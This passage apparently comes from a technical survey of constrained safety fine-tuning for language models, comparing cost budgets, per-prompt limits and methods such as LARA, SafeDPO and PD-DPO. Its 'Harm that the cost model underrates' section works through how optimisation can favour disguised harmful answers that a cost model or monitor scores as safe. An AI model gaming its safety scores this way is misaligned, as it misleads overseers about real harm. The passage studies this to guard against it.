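| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.89 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| −4 | 0.605 | −4.13 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.38 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| −4.5 | 17.373 | −4.52 | 0.24 to 2.48 |

The average cost was within budget in every row, but no multiplier met a budget of −5. The shadow price rises steeply near a budget of −4.5 because the system can only choose among 20 answers, and even the least harmful of them rarely has a cost much below that.

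### An average can hide violations

Suppose a learned cost model scores a policy's answers to 90 prompts at −1 and its answers to 10 others at 5. The average is −0.4, so the policy stays within a budget of zero, although annotators would call nearly all of its answers to the 10 prompts unsafe. If training without a penalty produces this policy, the constraint has slack and the optimal multiplier is zero, so adding the constraint doesn't change the policy.

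The first row of the LARA table is an example of a zero multiplier. The Llama model's average cost was already −3.50, so a budget of −3 changed nothing. Chittepu and colleagues set the budget at −4 for this model but at 0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size, which started with a higher average cost. If they trained the cost models only on comparisons, as they describe, the zero point is arbitrary and neither budget measures how much harm is permitted.

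A stricter alternative gives each prompt its own limit and multiplier $\lambda(x)$. In the example, the multiplier would stay at zero for the 90 prompts and rise for the other 10. The average reward can't be higher than under the shared budget, because every policy that meets all the separate limits also meets the shared budget. But the loss falls only on the prompts that need a change. Tightening the shared budget is less precise, since the policy may respond by making its answers to the 90 prompts even safer.

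*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) describes a general version of this idea. For each prompt, the designer defines a set of acceptable distributions over answers, and training aims at the closest distribution in that set. Suppose unsafe answers may have a probability of at most 1%. If the model would otherwise give unsafe answers 90% of the time, the closest acceptable distribution is 2.22 nats away, compared with only 0.003 nats if it would give them 2% of the time. The paper's language-model experiments cover consistency in maths and trivia answers, so they don't measure how such a safety limit affects helpfulness.

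If each prompt has its own limit, the cost model's zero point must be right for every prompt. Otherwise, a safe prompt can appear to be over budget and a dangerous one within it. An average limit is less sensitive to these errors, because the unknown offsets for different prompts combine into one constant, which the designer can account for when setting the budget.

Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO considers each pair of answers separately. If the more helpful answer in a training pair is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps their labels so that training favours the safe one. When Chittepu and colleagues scored answers with cost and reward models, SafeDPO's were less helpful than those from best-of-N with LARA, which was competitive on harmlessness. The two methods were comparable when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. SafeDPO and LARA differ in many ways, so these tests don't show how much helpfulness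 is lost by judging pairs separately.

Two earlier methods by Chittepu and colleagues change the constraint instead. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the limit holds, and RAD (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with a target distribution. The simplest such comparison requires the share of answers above any given cost to be no larger than in the target. This detects the 10 dangerous prompts if the target has fewer answers with a cost of 5.

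High confidence about an average doesn't reveal them. In the 90-and-10 example, the cost has a standard deviation of 1.8. With 100 prompts, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is therefore about $-0.4 + 0.3 = -0.1$, so the policy still passes.

A high-confidence limit requires a safety margin, and the reward lost to that margin depends on the shadow price. In the LARA table, a margin of 0.25 on a budget of −4 would reduce reward by 0.15 to 0.41 units, while going from no penalty to the −4 budget reduced it by 0.08 to 0.22.

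### Harm that the cost model underrates

An optimiser favours any answer with a high reward and a low cost score, including harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. A stronger penalty can make these harmful answers more common. Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference model refuses 50% of the time, gives an openly harmful answer 49.9% of the time and gives a disguised harmful answer 0.1% of the time. Both harmful answers have a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, while refusal has a reward of 0. But the cost model scores the disguised answer 0, the same as a refusal. With $\beta = 0.2$, the tilt formula gives the following policies.

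| λ | Refusal | Openly harmful | Disguised | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 99.1% | 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 43.6% | 43.5% | 12.9% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 1.54 | 73.3% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 0 | 0.23 |

With a budget of 0.05, the primal-dual update would settle at about $\lambda = 1.54$. The policy's measured cost would then meet the budget, but its true cost would be more than five times the budget. Raising $\lambda$ further barely helps, because the cost model assigns no cost to the answers that remain. A weaker KL penalty makes the problem worse. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 4$, the policy would give the disguised answer 98% of the time. The cost penalty still reduces true harm in this example, but by much less than it reduces the measured cost.

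Best-of-N limits this effect because it can only return answers the reference model generated, but this protection weakens as $N$ grows. The disguised answer appears at least once among 20 samples 2% of the time, so best-of-20 returns it at most 2% of the time, whatever score the cost model gives it.

One result from Chittepu and colleagues' experiments suggests that cost scores and judged harm can diverge. The cost model they used for evaluation scored best-of-N answers as highly harmful without a penalty and much safer at $\lambda = 0.6$. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same methods barely changed as $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2.

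They attribute this to the judge. Across all methods and settings, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. If a judge merges the two qualities, its ratings would barely change when one increases at the expense of the other. Du and colleagues saw a similar correlation with GPT-4 and suggest that it rates safer answers as more helpful because the test questions concern safety. The judge could plausibly explain the flat ratings, but they would also result if the penalty mainly changed features that affect the cost model's score without making answers much safer. Human ratings of the same answers could distinguish these explanations.

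One remedy is to add to each answer's predicted cost a margin that grows with the cost model's uncertainty. In the example at $\lambda = 1.54$, adding 0.5 to only the disguised answer's cost would cut its share from 21.8% to 0.6%. The margin has to differ between answers, because adding 0.5 to every cost is the same as lowering the budget by 0.5, and the disguised answer would still score as safe as a refusal. As with pessimistic reward models, the method fails if the cost model's uncertainty is low on an answer it scores wrongly.

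In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose training against the worst objective in a set of plausible ones. If that set contains every cost function consistent with the data, training scores each policy by its highest plausible cost. They prove convergence to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement, but this may not be the best policy. Their language-model experiment used a 70-million-parameter model and tracked whether the objective converged. It treated the multiplier, not the cost function, as uncertain, so it doesn't test whether the approach protects against a wrong cost model.

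Collecting more labels addresses the error itself. The guarantee for PD-DPO depends on how well the comparisons cover the answers that the trained policies give, which can be very different from those in the original data. Du and colleagues therefore propose a second version that gives a bonus to poorly covered answers during training and collects annotators' labels for them. An uncertainty margin does the opposite, steering the policy away from such answers. Exploration makes sense while annotators are reading the answers, but a margin is safer once the policy is in public use.

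Testing with a separate cost model can reveal the training model's errors if the two models don't share them. Du and colleagues used different cost models for adjusting the multiplier and for evaluation, but both came from the Safe RLHF project and may make similar errors. The same caution applies to penalties on a monitor's alarms, since a policy can trigger fewer alarms without behaving better.

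### New prompts

Whether a policy meets a limit on average cost depends on the mix of prompts. In the 90-and-10 example, the policy exceeds the limit once more than one prompt in six is dangerous, even if its answer to each prompt stays the same. At one in five, the average cost rises from −0.4 to 0.2. Users choose the prompts, and some look for ones that produce harmful answers. A separate limit for each prompt doesn't depend on the mix, although the policy or the cost model may still fail on kinds of prompts absent from training.

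Random variation is a smaller problem when the new prompts come from the same source. With a standard deviation of 1.8, an average over 2,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.04. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated LARA on training prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled for harm, and tested it on the dataset's separate test prompts. The budgets held on the test prompts, but this is little evidence that they would hold for users who ask different kinds of questions.

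In such cases, they suggest recalculating $\lambda$ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values. This protects against an unlucky sample, but resampling can't produce a kind of prompt that the calibration set lacks. LARA's more useful advantage is that recalibration takes little compute. If the mix of prompts changes, the developer can sample and score new answers and update $\lambda$ without retraining the language model.

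In Du and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of methods also changed with the prompts. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on that dataset and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Beaver-v3 did best on PKU-SafeRLHF, but PD-DPO did best on TruthfulQA. Du and colleagues also compared the four budgets on PKU-SafeRLHF's test prompts, then reported results for the chosen budget on the same prompts. A budget chosen this way needs another test on new prompts, as does a checkpoint chosen for its measured cost.
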